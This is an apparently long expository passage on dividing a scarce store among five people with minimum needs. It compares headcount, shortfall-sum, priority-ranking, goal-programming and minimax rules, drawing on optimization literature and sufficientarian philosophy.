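Solvers avoid trying them all by first letting each y take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. In the example, the best solution fills A, B and C and gives the other 6 units to D, so y_D = 0.25, y_E = 1 and the total is 1.25. When every y must be 0 or 1, the total can't be lower than 1.25, so at least two people must fall short. Filling A, B and C leaves exactly two short, so the solver can stop. When the bound is less tight, it has to split the problem into the cases y_D =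 0 and y_D = 1 and repeat the process in each.

Operations researchers call the general task the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is to find the largest set of constraints that can all hold at once. Pfetsch solves the equivalent problem of dropping as few constraints as possible while dropping at least one from every irreducible infeasible subset. For the five people, each row of the earlier table of conflicts becomes a condition such as y_B + y_C + y_E ≥ 1, and the smallest solutions are the six pairs of floors that a planner could drop. Larger problems can have exponentially many such subsets, so his algorithm generates them only as needed.

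Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, note that the problem is NP-hard and difficult to approximate. How difficult it is to approximate depends on whether the planner counts the constraints kept or the constraints dropped. Pfetsch cites a fast method that always keeps at least half as many constraints as the best solution does. He also cites a proof that, on the usual assumptions about computing, no fast method can keep the number of dropped constraints within any fixed multiple of the minimum. If 990 of 1,000 constraints can hold together, a method that guarantees half may keep 495 and drop 505, when dropping 10 would do. If each constraint is one person's floor, that would leave 495 more people short than necessary.

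Those results allow any constraint to be dropped, but a planner with a nearly empty store has to keep the supply limit. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) proves that the problem stays NP-hard when some constraints are mandatory.

A single store of a single good is an easy exception. The planner serves the smallest needs first until the supply runs out. No other group of the same size can need less, so no other choice serves more people. This method can fail with two goods. Suppose P needs 1 unit of food and 10 of water, Q and R each need 5 of both, and the store holds 10 of each. Serving the smallest food need first uses all the water on P, when the store could have served both Q and R.

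NP-hard problems can often still be solved at useful sizes. The mathematics paper *Optimizing over iid distributions and the Beat the Average game* (2024) works out by hand that at most 28 of 30 inequalities can hold at once. For larger cases it uses solvers such as Gurobi or CPLEX, and it reports satisfying 8,076 inequalities in a system of 9,690.

### Six ways to lift three people

The store's 18 units can bring three people up to the floor but not four, since even the four smallest needs add up to 20. Six different groups of three fit within that limit.

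| Lifted to the floor | Units used | Units left | What the other two hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 6 | D 2, E 0 |
| A, B, D | 14 | 4 | C 4, E 0 |
| A, B, E | 16 | 2 | C 4, D 2 |
| A, C, D | 16 | 2 | B 6, E 0 |
| A, C, E | 18 | 0 | B 6, D 2 |
| B, C, D | 18 | 0 | A 8, E 0 |

All six trios leave two people short, so the planner cannot choose between them by headcount. Drawing lots among the trios would give the five people unequal chances. A is in five of the six and E is in two, so A would have a five in six chance of being chosen and E a one in three chance.

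After the planner brings A, B and C up to their minimums, 6 units remain. D needs 8 more and E needs 10 more, so the 6 units can't reduce the number of people left short. Giving them to D scores the same as wasting them, so a solver can easily return a plan that leaves them unused. With the minrelax option and transport cost as the original objective, the solver would look for the cheapest plan that leaves only two people short. If every unit costs the same to deliver, that plan sends 12 units to A, B and C and nothing to D or E. D would have 2 units and E none, with 6 units still in the store.

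A second criterion, used only to break ties, prevents this waste. If the planner chooses a plan with the smallest total shortfall from those with the lowest count, the planner hands out all 18 units, but all six trios still tie with a total shortfall of 12. Breaking ties by the sum of squared shortfalls narrows the choice to three plans, which raise A, B and one of C, D and E. In each, three people end at 10 and two at 4.

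A tie-breaker can't help a plan that leaves more people short than another plan does. The spread plan puts A at 8 and everyone else at 7.5. All five people are below the floor, so it ranks no better under the headcount rule than handing out nothing.

Extra supply can also make things worse for the person who has least. With 20 units, the store can bring four people up to their minimum, but only if they are A, B, C and D. Increasing supply from 18 to 20 units would therefore reduce E's chance in a draw from one in three to zero.

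### Enough for as many people as possible

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the classic statement of sufficientarianism, Harry Frankfurt argued that it doesn't matter in itself whether some people have more than others. He concluded that when there isn't enough for everyone, resources should be distributed so that as many people as possible have enough. Philosophers call this view headcount sufficientarianism.

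Economists have since looked for short lists of principles, or axioms, that only this way of ranking outcomes satisfies. The lists are useful to critics, because anyone who rejects the ranking must reject at least one axiom. In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) measure each person's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that an ordering of all possible distributions satisfies four axioms if and only if it ranks them by the number of people at or above some threshold.

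| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If nobody is worse off in plan P than in plan Q, P is at least as good as Q. |
| Separability | A comparison of two plans ignores anyone who has the same level in both. |
| Prioritarian threshold | There is some level such that having everyone exactly there is better than having one person below it, however high a level the others share. |
| Absolute individual improvement | If P is better than Q, then P stays at least as good after one person rises to the highest possible level in P, whatever happens to that person in Q. |

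A critic would drop the last axiom, absolute individual improvement, and an example with the sum rule shows why. Take two people, a floor of 10 and a highest possible level of 20. Plan P leaves them with 8 and 6, a total shortfall of 6, and plan Q leaves them with 3 and 9, a total of 8. The sum rule favours P. Now raise the first person to 20 in P and to 19 in Q. The total shortfalls become 4 and 1, so the sum rule switches to Q. Under Q the second person has 3 more units, which they badly need, and the first has one fewer, which they would hardly notice. Absolute individual improvement forbids that switch. Alcantud and colleagues acknowledge that the principle can have extremely inegalitarian consequences, and they present it as a feature of sufficientarianism without defending it.

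The sum rule satisfies the other three axioms, as do the sum of squared shortfalls and leximin, which puts the worst-off person first. Dropping absolute individual improvement is therefore enough to allow every rule that a critic of counting the people left short is likely to want. Someone who adds up wellbeing would also have to drop the prioritarian threshold, because a large enough gain to others would outweigh one person falling just below the threshold.

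Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, rank allocations of observable goods, such as food and clean water, instead of measuring wellbeing. Two of their axioms, separability and symmetry, are familiar. Symmetry means that swapping two people's goods leaves society equally well off. The new axiom, sufficientarian judgment, starts with everyone holding the same goods. If a change to Alice's goods makes society worse off, no change to Bob's goods can then make it better. For example, if society is worse off when Alice drops from 5 units to 0 while Bob keeps 5, raising Bob to 7 does not help.

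These axioms allow only two grades of consumption, enough and not enough. Suppose a ranking treats 7 units as better for a person than 5, and 5 as better than 0. With Alice at 0 and Bob at 5, sufficientarian judgment implies that raising Bob to 7 is no improvement. But separability implies that if 7 is better than 5 for Bob in one situation, it is better whatever Alice has. A ranking with three grades therefore can't satisfy both axioms. The axioms don't include a threshold, so its existence is a result of the proof.

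If we also assume that more is never worse and that one good can't make up for the lack of another, the line becomes a bundle, such as 15 litres of water and half a kilo of food. Counting the people below the line then has a practical advantage over adding up their shortfalls, because the choice of units doesn't affect who is below it.

A critic of this version would drop or weaken sufficientarian judgment. In the weaker form that Chambers and Ye study, a gain for Bob may improve matters but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. For two people, every ranking that satisfies this form, symmetry and separability is a version of leximin. Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, point out that the original form conflicts with strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better whenever someone gains and nobody loses. For example,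 giving the 6 leftover units to D helps D and harms no one, but the number of people left short stays the same.

### Who gains and who pays

When supply is scarce, minimising the number of people left short favours those just below the floor, because they need the least to reach it. E has nothing and needs 10 units. With 10 units in the store, the planner could lift E to the floor, but under the headcount rule the planner lifts A and B instead and has 4 units left over.

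Under this rule, an improvement that leaves someone below the floor also counts for nothing. The philosopher Jay Zameska makes this point in a commentary on Torbjörn Tännsjö's book *Setting Health-Care Priorities*. With a threshold of 10, Zameska compares two people at −10 each with two people at −100 and −1,000. The total shortfalls are 40 and 1,120, but the headcount is two in both cases.

Taking from people who are very badly off can reduce the number left short. Suppose the store is empty and the planner can move what people already hold. The planner gives C's 4 units to B and D's 2 units to A, which brings both recipients to 10. The number of people short falls from five to three, but C and D now have nothing, like E. The total shortfall stays at 30, so the transfers are no improvement under the sum rule, and the sum of squares rises from 220 to 300. The original program prevents such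 transfers by banning negative amounts, which means the planner can't take food back. But the ban protects only what people hold at the start, so it doesn't protect someone who depends on a ration that the planner sets afresh each month.

Philosophers call this the upward transfers objection. Zameska quotes a severe version from Richard Arneson, in which a planner could raise millions of people from hellish lives to a moderate quality of life just short of the threshold. The planner could instead use the same resources to give one person already just below the threshold the tiny gain needed to cross it. Minimising the number of people left short means helping the one person, however many millions the other option would help.

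### Replies, and goods that need a full dose

Some goods do nothing unless a person gets enough of them. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need at least five units of food or medicine to survive, and 40 units are available. An equal split gives everyone four, and everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Below the required dose, a large shortfall is no worse than a small one, so the number of people left short captures everything that matters. The same is true of seats on an evacuation flight or kidneys for transplant, because nobody can use half of one.

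If the five people each needed 10 units of such a drug, the headcount rule would correctly reject the spread plan, which would cure nobody. The 6 units left after lifting A, B and C would be no use to D or E, at least until the next delivery. The planner would still have to choose among the six trios, and might well draw lots.

Food is different, since each unit below the floor does some good. But there is often a lower level beneath which people starve. For such cases, Alcantud and colleagues describe a criterion with two thresholds. It first maximises the number of people above the lower one, then uses the number above the higher one to break ties. If the lower threshold is 4 units, D needs 2 units and E needs 4 to reach it, which leaves 12. Those 12 bring A and B up to 10, along with one of C, D and E. Three people reach the floor, as many as under the plain count, and nobody has less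 than 4. Usually, though, adding the lower threshold means that fewer people reach the higher one.

No single threshold avoids both problems. At 4 units, everyone reaches the threshold with 6 units, and the rule doesn't determine how to distribute the other 12. At 10, it allows the transfers from C and D. Alcantud and colleagues accept this dilemma, which they credit to Paula Casal. They think each criticism has a fair answer on its own. Letting one person live decently instead of having everyone live barely tolerable lives resembles triage, and once everyone is thriving, distribution matters much less. But the first answer is convincing only when the threshold is low, and the second only when it is high.

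Zameska accepts upward transfers to avoid letting many small benefits outweigh one very large one, which he finds at least as bad. He takes a case from Yitzhak Benbaji in which 100,000 young people are dying of the same disease. The same money could cure one of them completely or give all 100,000 one very pleasant day, and the case stipulates that the pleasant days add up to more wellbeing. A rule that adds up benefits, even one that gives extra weight to the worst off, will choose the pleasant days if there are enough of them, while counting the people above the threshold selects the cure.

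This is a good objection to adding up small benefits, but it gives less support to counting the people left short than Zameska suggests. In Benbaji's case the person who crosses the threshold also gains far more than anyone else could, while in Arneson's that person gains almost nothing. Someone who chooses the cure in Benbaji's case and the millions in Arneson's may be responding to how much each individual stands to gain rather than to whether anyone crosses the threshold.

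Zameska's proposal, revised lexical sufficientarianism, first minimises the number of people below the threshold, then the total shortfall, and only then counts gains above the threshold. It would put the 6 leftover units to use. With a fixed population, its first step is the headcount rule, so it still allows C's and D's food to go to A and B. Its advantage appears when the population changes. Adding two people who don't have enough is worse under Zameska's view, but a planner who maximises the number of people who have enough is indifferent to it. As under the sum rule, the death of someone below the threshold still counts as an improvement unless the planner keeps the dead on the list.

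### The same disagreement in poverty statistics

Economists face this choice whenever they measure poverty. The headcount ratio is the share of people below the poverty line. The poverty gap also records how far below it they are. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put both into one formula in 1984:

P_α = (1/n) Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α, taken over everyone with yᵢ below z

where n is the number of people, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is person i's income. At α = 0, everyone below the line counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount ratio. At α = 1 it gives the average gap as a share of the line, and at α = 2 it squares each gap first. When everyone has the same floor, these correspond to Gurobi's settings 2, 0 and 1. For the five people, with the floor as the poverty line, the measures are:

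| Plan | Headcount ratio | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing handed out | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| A, B and C lifted, 6 units left in the store | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| A, C and E lifted | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| D and E lifted | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| A at 8, everyone else at 7.5 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Empty store, C's and D's food moved to A and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The spread plan has the worst possible headcount ratio and the lowest squared gap in the table. Taking C's and D's food improves the headcount ratio, leaves the poverty gap unchanged and makes the squared gap worse than if the planner had done nothing.

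Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a new measure to avoid shortcomings in those then in use. He required that measured poverty rise both when a poor person's income falls and when a poor person gives money to someone richer. The headcount ratio fails both tests, and the poverty gap passes only the first. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, also gives weaker versions of these tests, for changes in which nobody crosses the poverty line. The headcount ratio passes the weaker test about falling incomes, but only because it doesn't change.

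A count can still be useful as a description. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* notes that critics and even some advocates of sufficientarianism reject counting as a guide to redistribution. It suggests using such ratings to show whether people have enough, and designing the remedy by other criteria if they don't. An aid agency could publish the number of people below the floor and allocate food by some other rule. But if donors judge the agency by the published number, its staff will have a reason to start with A and leave E until last.

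## What happens if some floors are ranked above others?

An aid agency that doesn't want its staff to start with A can write down in advance whose floor, or which need, comes first. Preemptive goal programming turns this ranking into a plan by meeting the top goal as fully as possible, then meeting each later goal as fully as possible without giving up anything achieved on the goals above it. FICO's *Goal Programming* describes higher-level goals as infinitely more important than lower ones, whereas the weighted version gives each missed unit a finite penalty.

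### One priority at a time

The planner solves a sequence of linear programs, one for each priority. Suppose the planner ranks the five people by how little they hold, so that E comes first and A last. The first program minimises only d_E, E's shortfall. The minimum is 0, because the store can give E 10 units. The planner then adds the constraint d_E ≤ 0, so that E's shortfall stays at 0 in every later program, and minimises d_D.

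| Step | Minimise | Best value | Constraint added | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d_E | 0 | d_E ≤ 0 | 8 |
| 2 | d_D | 0 | d_D ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 3 | d_C | 6 | d_C ≤ 6 | 0 |
| 4 | d_B | 4 | d_B ≤ 4 | 0 |
| 5 | d_A | 2 | none | 0 |

E and D end at 10, A at 8, B at 6 and C at 4. The planner set out to help the worst off, but C ends up with the least. This happens because the list ranks named people, and their order stays fixed as the planner hands out food. D's last 6 units took D from 4 to 10 while C stayed at 4. Lexicographic minimax avoids this by ordering the sizes of the shortfalls instead of named people.

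There are 120 ways to put five people in order. The sum rule can't tell the resulting plans apart, so the list decides everything.

One level can also hold several goals. If children's floors form the first level and adults' floors the second, the planner minimises the sum of the children's shortfalls, weighted if some count for more, before considering the adults' shortfalls.

### Aims, needs and people

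The word "priority" can refer to three quite different rankings, and people who accept one of them may well reject another.

The mildest ranking puts floors above all other aims, such as cost or speed. Gurobi's minrelax option, the tie-breaker described earlier, does this. On the company's support forum, Keyur asked in *What is the difference between minrelax = False and minrelax = True* what happens when the option is off. Keyur was told that the solver then drops the original objective, and that the objective can look better than it would in the best plan that meets every constraint, because the solver's plan breaks some of them. A plan that leaves people 12 units short, for instance, costs less to deliver than one that brings everyone to 10. A manager who compares this month's transport bill with last month's will see a saving, but part of it comes from not delivering food.

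If minimizing cost ranks above meeting the floors, the model will choose to deliver nothing, because that is the cheapest plan and the floors can only decide between plans that cost the same.

A planner can also rank kinds of need, such as water above food. Suppose ten people have nothing, each has a floor of 15 litres of water and half a kilo of food, and one truck can carry 100 kg. The water needed to meet all ten floors weighs 150 kg. With water ranked first, the truck carries 100 litres of water and no food, and each person gets 10 litres. Replacing 5 kg of that water with food would have met all ten food floors and left each person with half a litre less water.

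A ranking of needs would be easier to defend if the people affected shared it. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point about the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which gives liberty strict priority over material goods. *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Arrow, 1973) describes Rawls's main argument as the claim that each individual would refuse to trade liberty for wealth, at least beyond a certain level of wealth. Arrow calls this an empirical judgment, and adds that if it were true, adding up people's satisfactions would also put liberty first. The ten people would surely swap half a litre of water for a day's food, so a strict ranking of water over food reflects the planner's priorities rather than theirs.

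Some philosophers refuse to rank needs. Martha Nussbaum holds that justice requires a minimum level of each of ten capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, and that none can stand in for another. Timmer considers a case with three people. Rich has enough of two capabilities, Poor lacks the first and Superpoor lacks the second. On Nussbaum's view, Poor has priority over Rich for the first capability, and Superpoor has priority over Rich for the second. But her view doesn't settle whether to help Poor or Superpoor first, which a planner with one truck would have to decide.

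Ranking people is the most contentious of the three. An agency may put children, pregnant women or patients first because the same shortfall harms them more. That ranking reflects a difference in harm, which the model could instead represent with a higher floor or a steeper penalty for shortfalls in those groups. A ranking by citizenship or date of registration doesn't reflect such a difference. The solver handles both kinds of ranking the same way, so anyone reviewing the plan should ask for the reason behind each level.

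### Letting an earlier result slip

Under strict priority, a planner can have to give up a large gain on a lower-ranked floor for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one, as in the water ranking. A common remedy is a tolerance, an amount by which each result may get worse once the planner has found its best value. Letting the total water shortfall on the truck rise by 10 per cent, from 50 litres to 55, frees 5 kg, enough to meet every food floor.

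FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* (2020) gives an example with two variables and one constraint, 42x + 13y ≤ 100. The first goal may be up to 10 per cent worse than its best value, and the second up to 4 units worse. The table compares the result with the one under strict priority.

| Goal, in order | Aim | Strict priority | With tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 2y − 20 | as large as possible | −4.62 | −4.96 |
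| −3x + 15y − 48 | as small as possible | 67.38 | 55.13 |
| 1.5x + 21y − 3.8 | as large as possible | 157.74 | 141.94 |

Under strict priority, the first goal allows only one plan, x = 0 and y = 7.69, so the other two goals have no influence on the result. With the tolerances, the first goal gets worse by 0.35 and the second improves by about 12. The third goal also gets worse, because its good value under strict priority was a coincidence. FICO gives the third goal a tolerance of 20 per cent too, but this has no effect because no goal comes after it.

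The slip that a percentage tolerance allows depends on where zero lies. Ten per cent of the first goal's best value is 0.46. Without the constant −20 in the formula, the best value would be 15.38, and a 10 per cent tolerance would allow a slip of 1.54. For the five people, E's best shortfall is 0, so a 10 per cent tolerance doesn't let E lose anything. If the store held 20 units, E and D would still take 18, and C would get the other 2 and be 4 short. Ten per cent of 4 is 0.4, which the planner could then take from C and give to B. A percentage tolerance on shortfalls therefore lets the planner take from people below their floor but not from people who have reached it. If the tolerance were 10 per cent of the ration instead, E could lose 1 of 10 units.

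Tolerances can also add up in ways the planner did not intend. Suppose that the store holds 18 units and each person's shortfall may exceed its best value by up to 2 units, with E still first and A last. E and D each give up 2 units, which lets C reach 8. C then gives up 2 units so that B can reach 8, and B gives up 2 so that A can reach 10. A ends at 10, B and C at 6, and D and E at 8. Only A reaches the floor, despite being last on the list, because each program uses all the slack it can to minimise its own goal and no later program takes units from A. If only E and D have a tolerance, C keeps its 8 units, and B ends at 6 and the others at 8. A planner should therefore run the whole sequence before publishing a tolerance that seems harmless at each level.

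### A lower floor for everyone

Ranking people by name left C at 4. The planner can instead rank levels of provision, first guaranteeing everyone a lower floor, then using what remains towards the full floor of 10. Let the lower floor be 7, or 70 per cent of the full one, a proportion that food aid planners also use as a limit for rations. A already has 8. The other four need 1, 3, 5 and 7 units to reach the lower floor, or 16 in all. The remaining 2 units are exactly enough to raise A to 10.

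The last 2 units go to A, who had the most to begin with, because A is the only person they can bring to 10. This follows from counting how many people reach 10 at the upper level. If the planner instead minimises the sum of squared shortfalls there, B, C, D and E get half a unit each, which brings them to 7.5.

The choice of lower floor also determines how many people can reach the upper one:

| Lower floor | Units it takes | Units left | People who can then reach 10 |
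|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

With 15 units in the store, a lower floor of 7 also fails, by 1 unit. All the food goes toward the lower floor, so the upper floor has no effect. The planner faces the original question again with smaller numbers, because the two-level rule doesn't determine whether B, C, D or E bears the missing unit alone or the four share it. Timmer (2022) makes a related objection in *Weighted sufficientarianisms* to giving strict priority to everyone having enough. When goods are scarce, few distributions achieve that, so in practice the priority leaves most of the decision to some other rule. A lower floor is useful only if the planner sets it low enough to be met in a bad month.

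International law contains a two-level floor of this kind. The treaty on economic, social and cultural rights commits states to achieve those rights progressively, as far as their resources allow. In General Comment No. 3 (1990), the UN committee that monitors the treaty added a minimum core obligation, which requires every state to ensure at least minimum essential levels of each right. If any significant number of people lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic forms of education, the Committee presumes that the state is failing in its obligations. A state that says it lacks the resources bears the burden of proof.

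This ranks the minimum levels above a state's other uses of its money and, in effect, above fuller provision for people who already have the minimum. The Committee lists the four needs without ranking them, so a government that can afford emergency food or primary schools, but not both, gets no guidance on which to fund. The trigger depends on how many people fall below the minimum. The comment doesn't say whose minimum should go unmet, beyond requiring states to protect vulnerable people through relatively low-cost targeted programmes even when resources are severely constrained.

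### Priorities that do nothing, and gains left in the store

In the sequence that begins with E, the store was empty after D, so the last three steps changed nothing. C, B and A would have ended up with the same amounts if the planner had reordered them or left them out. Operations researchers call such goals redundant. Amador and Romero (1989) examined 20 published cases and found that almost 26 per cent of the priority levels were redundant.

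Redundancy is harmless when a goal has no influence because the plan already meets it. But when the levels represent people, redundancy can mislead them. If a public list places C third out of five, C may believe that their claim counts for something, when third place has no more effect on the plan than last. A planner can test for this by deleting the lower levels and solving again. If the plan stays the same, the agency should say that the levels below D don't affect it. Tolerances reduce the problem because they leave the later goals some room, as they did in FICO's example.

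Ranked levels can also lead to Pareto-inefficient plans, in which someone could gain without anyone else losing. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, report that specialists strongly criticise goal programming for this fault. Suppose the store holds 17 units and meeting the lower floor of 7 takes 16. If the upper level counts the people who reach 10, the last unit can't raise that count, because even A needs 2 units to get there. The solver may leave it in the store while four people stay at 7.

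A last priority that minimises the total shortfall prevents this, as it did under the headcount rule. *On goal programming formulations* studies this more generally by writing the reference point method, a related technique that also starts from a set of targets, as a lexicographic goal program. It then checks whether the solutions are Pareto-efficient and how equitably they treat the individual goals by Rawls's standard.

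### Can large weights imitate a ranking?

Solving five programs in a row is more work than solving one with very large weights. Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that, for any given linear program, some set of finite weights gives exactly the same best plans as the strict ranking.

With two goals, a large enough weight on the first has the same effect as ranking it above the second, because a linear program has only finitely many corners and at least one best plan is always a corner. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two corners in how far they miss the first goal, and let M be the largest difference in how far they miss the second. A corner that is worse on the first goal is worse by at least δ, and it can make up at most M on the second. If the first goal's weight is more than M/δ times the second's, a gain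 on the second goal can never outweigh a loss on the first.

For the five people, the earlier weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the order from E to A, since each unit of supply removes one unit of shortfall wherever it goes. If a unit for E takes k units of supply, E's weight must be more than k times anyone else's. Weights of 5 for E and 4 for D put E first when nothing spoils on the road, but not when a quarter of E's food spoils, because k is then 1.33. The planner therefore has to work out the weights again whenever k changes. On the truck, if the planner measures each shortfall as a share of its floor, a kilo of food covers two people's floors and a litre of water covers a fifteenth of one, so water stays first only if its weight is more than 30 times that of food.

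In some problems, no finite weight exactly reproduces strict priority. Suppose E comes first and D second, and that D can plant grain taken from E's ration. If planting t units grows √t units for D, the return per unit is very large when t is small. With a weight of W on E's shortfall and 1 on D's, taking t units changes the weighted total by Wt − √t, which is lowest at t = 1/(4W²). The planner takes 0.0025 units from E at a weight of 10 and far less at 1,000, but would take nothing under strict priority. The difference is too small for E to notice, so a large weight is a reasonable substitute here.

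Very large weights can also cause rounding errors. If each of five levels needs a weight 1,000 times that of the next, the top weight is a trillion times the bottom one. Solvers have limited precision, so rounding can erase the effect of the lowest goals. Solving one priority at a time avoids this.

### The bottomless pit

The technical faults can be fixed, but strict priority also raises the moral question of whether a very small gain for the person at the top of the list should outweigh any loss, however large, to everyone below.

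Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Arrow calls this the maximin principle and objects that it lets any benefit to the worst off, no matter how small, outweigh any loss to someone better off, as long as the loss doesn't push that person below the worst off. He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them. Philosophers now call this the bottomless pit objection, because there is always a further procedure to pay for.

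The same thing happens on a small scale with the bad road. If a unit for E takes 10 units of supply and E is ranked first, the plan sends all 18 units to E and 1.8 arrive. The other four get nothing, although the same 18 units would have brought three of them to 10. E keeps its priority however much supply a unit takes, so at 100 per unit it gets 0.18 and the other four still get nothing.

Rawls answered that such cases would not arise in a real society, because raising the prospects of the better off continually improves those of the worst off. Arrow finds this plainly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments in the same budget. He adds that if the claim were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so the distinctions Rawls drew between them would make no practical difference.

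A stronger defence of Rawls, which Arrow himself notes, is that he meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for each separate decision about who gets what. But this doesn't help the planner, who uses a priority list to make those separate decisions.

If E can reach the floor of 10 units, E's priority ends there, which limits how much the others can lose. If E can't reach it, as on the road where each unit delivered takes 10 from the store, E's priority can use up the whole store.

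### Is enough too much?

Giving floors priority is also open to objection when the person who comes first is barely below their floor. Many sufficientarians hold that giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, comes strictly before every other distributive goal. Knight (2021) argues in *Enough is too much* that this demands more than justice requires. He sets "enough" at 100 units and describes a series of choices in which one side has someone at 99.

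| What strict priority overlooks | Option that leaves someone at 99 | Option that strict priority selects |
|---|---|---|
| How much people gain | A 200, B 99 | A 100, B 100 |
| How many people gain | ten people at 200, one at 99 | all eleven at 100 |
| What people deserve | hard workers 200, idlers 99 | hard workers 100, idlers 200 |
| Fairness among those with enough | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |

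In the second case, the ten could be ten billion and the answer would be the same. In the third, Knight supposes that the hard workers deserve 200 and the idlers 90. He adds the fourth himself. Sufficientarians often allow concerns about equality to apply once everybody has enough, but here not everybody does, so those concerns never apply. Oddly, one unit for the third person therefore determines how the other two divide 400.

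Roger Crisp, one of the sufficientarians Knight criticises, gives strict priority only to benefits that are not trivial. This is effectively a tolerance. If B's shortfall may increase by 1 unit, the planner can choose 200 for A and 99 for B. Knight replies that the line between trivial and non-trivial is also a sharp edge, because an infinitesimal change in a benefit can move it from almost no weight to absolute priority. A solver's tolerance has the same edge. With a tolerance of 1, the planner must still reject 200 for A and 98 for B, so A loses 100 units to give B 2 more.

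Knight suggests that sufficientarians use a heavy weight instead of a strict ranking, but weights can reproduce the problem. In his example, a unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. The pair (200, 99) then scores 20,199 and the pair (100, 100) scores 20,200, so the weights make the same choice as strict priority. Any weight above 100 does this in the two-person case, and the case with eleven people needs a weight above 1,000. Sherali and Soyster's proof rests on the same fact, that a set of weights can agree with a ranking on every problem of a given size but will disagree with it on some bigger problem.

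Defenders of strict priority object to adding up small benefits. Zameska extends the case of the 100,000 sick young people and the pleasant day to a pleasant minute. If small benefits add up, enough pleasant minutes would also outweigh the claims of the sick. Knight replies with the example of a new airport that could replace a shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would queue for less time in nicer surroundings, but a handful of builders would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks it is permissible to build the airport, so small gains can sometimes outweigh grave harm to a few.

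That example is weaker than it looks, because each builder accepts a small risk and nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Many people would approve the terminal but refuse to injure one particular builder for the passengers' convenience. Knight would call that a bias towards identifiable victims, but a planner with a list of names is always deciding about identified people.

In every row of Knight's table, the person who is short is 1 unit from having enough. The cases are a strong argument against strict priority just under the floor, where a unit is worth little, but they don't cover someone at 10 out of 100. Arrow's case does concern people who are very badly off, but the procedure there gives them almost nothing. In all these examples, the benefit at the top of the list is small and the loss below it is large, and strict priority goes wrong because it ignores the size of the benefit.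 The objection is much weaker against an order that puts a starving person's first few units ahead of everyone else's comfort.

Timmer's reply to Knight keeps strict priority only when benefits below a low threshold are compared with benefits above a high one. The low threshold is perhaps the point where people can meet their basic needs, and the high one is where they have more than enough for a very good life. All other comparisons are weighted, so a large enough gain for people between the thresholds can outweigh a small gain for someone below the low one, but no gain above the high threshold can. Timmer thinks a purely weighted view is wrong to let enough extra comfort for people who already live very well outweigh the needs of the destitute.

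Timmer concedes that a minor gain for one destitute person would then outweigh an extra year of good life for a billion people above the high threshold. He replies that such a choice is unlikely, and that if the high threshold were set at a fortune of 30 million dollars, only about 295,000 people worldwide would have been above it in 2020. That reply depends on an extremely high threshold, because many more people are above it if it marks a very good life, as Timmer first suggests.

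The combination can also be inconsistent. Suppose 10 units between the thresholds outweigh 1 unit below the low one, and 10 units above the high threshold outweigh 1 unit between them. Then 100 units above the high threshold should outweigh 1 unit below the low one, but on this view no number of them can. To stay consistent, the view needs a cap on how much benefits above the high threshold can count for in total, however many people receive them.

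On Timmer's view, if a sixth person, F, already had 50 units and wanted some of the store's 18 for a party, strict priority would exclude F, and few people would object. The original five are all far below a high threshold, so the answer to the harder question, what C should get when D is at 8, depends on the weights.

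## What happens if the largest shortfall is reduced first?

A planner who wants neither a list of names nor a table of weights can look only at the sizes of the shortfalls and start with the largest. This is the minimax rule, which picks a plan whose largest shortfall is as small as possible. It needs one extra variable, t, that no shortfall may exceed:

minimise t

subject to d_A ≤ t, d_B ≤ t, d_C ≤ t, d_D ≤ t, d_E ≤ t

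together with the soft floors and the hard supply limit from before.

The smallest possible t for the five people is 2.5, which gives the spread plan from the earlier sections. A stays at 8, and B, C, D and E get 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 units to bring each of them to 7.5, so nobody reaches the floor of 10.

Ogryczak and Lahoda relate this rule to the others by raising each shortfall to the power p, adding the powers and taking the p-th root. Minimizing the result gives the sum rule at p = 1 and the same plan as squaring at p = 2. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, until in the limit it is the only one that counts. On the bad road, where a unit for E takes two from the store, E ends with nothing at p = 1, 4.3 at p = 2 and 6 under minimax. Ogryczak and Lahoda remarked in 1992 that goal programmers seldom used the minimax version, although it keeps the program linear.

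### Shortfalls that plain minimax leaves behind

Suppose nothing spoils on the road, but a washed-out bridge lets only 4 units through to E this month. E will be at least 6 short, so t can't go below 6. All plans that send E the 4 units and leave nobody else more than 6 short are then equally good. D needs 2 units to meet that condition, and the other 12 can stay in the store.

*Equity, Fairness and Multicriteria Optimization* gives the general reason. The sum of outcomes always improves when one person gains and nobody loses, so a plan that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal. The worst outcome may not change after such a gain, so the paper notes that maximising it may need further refinement.

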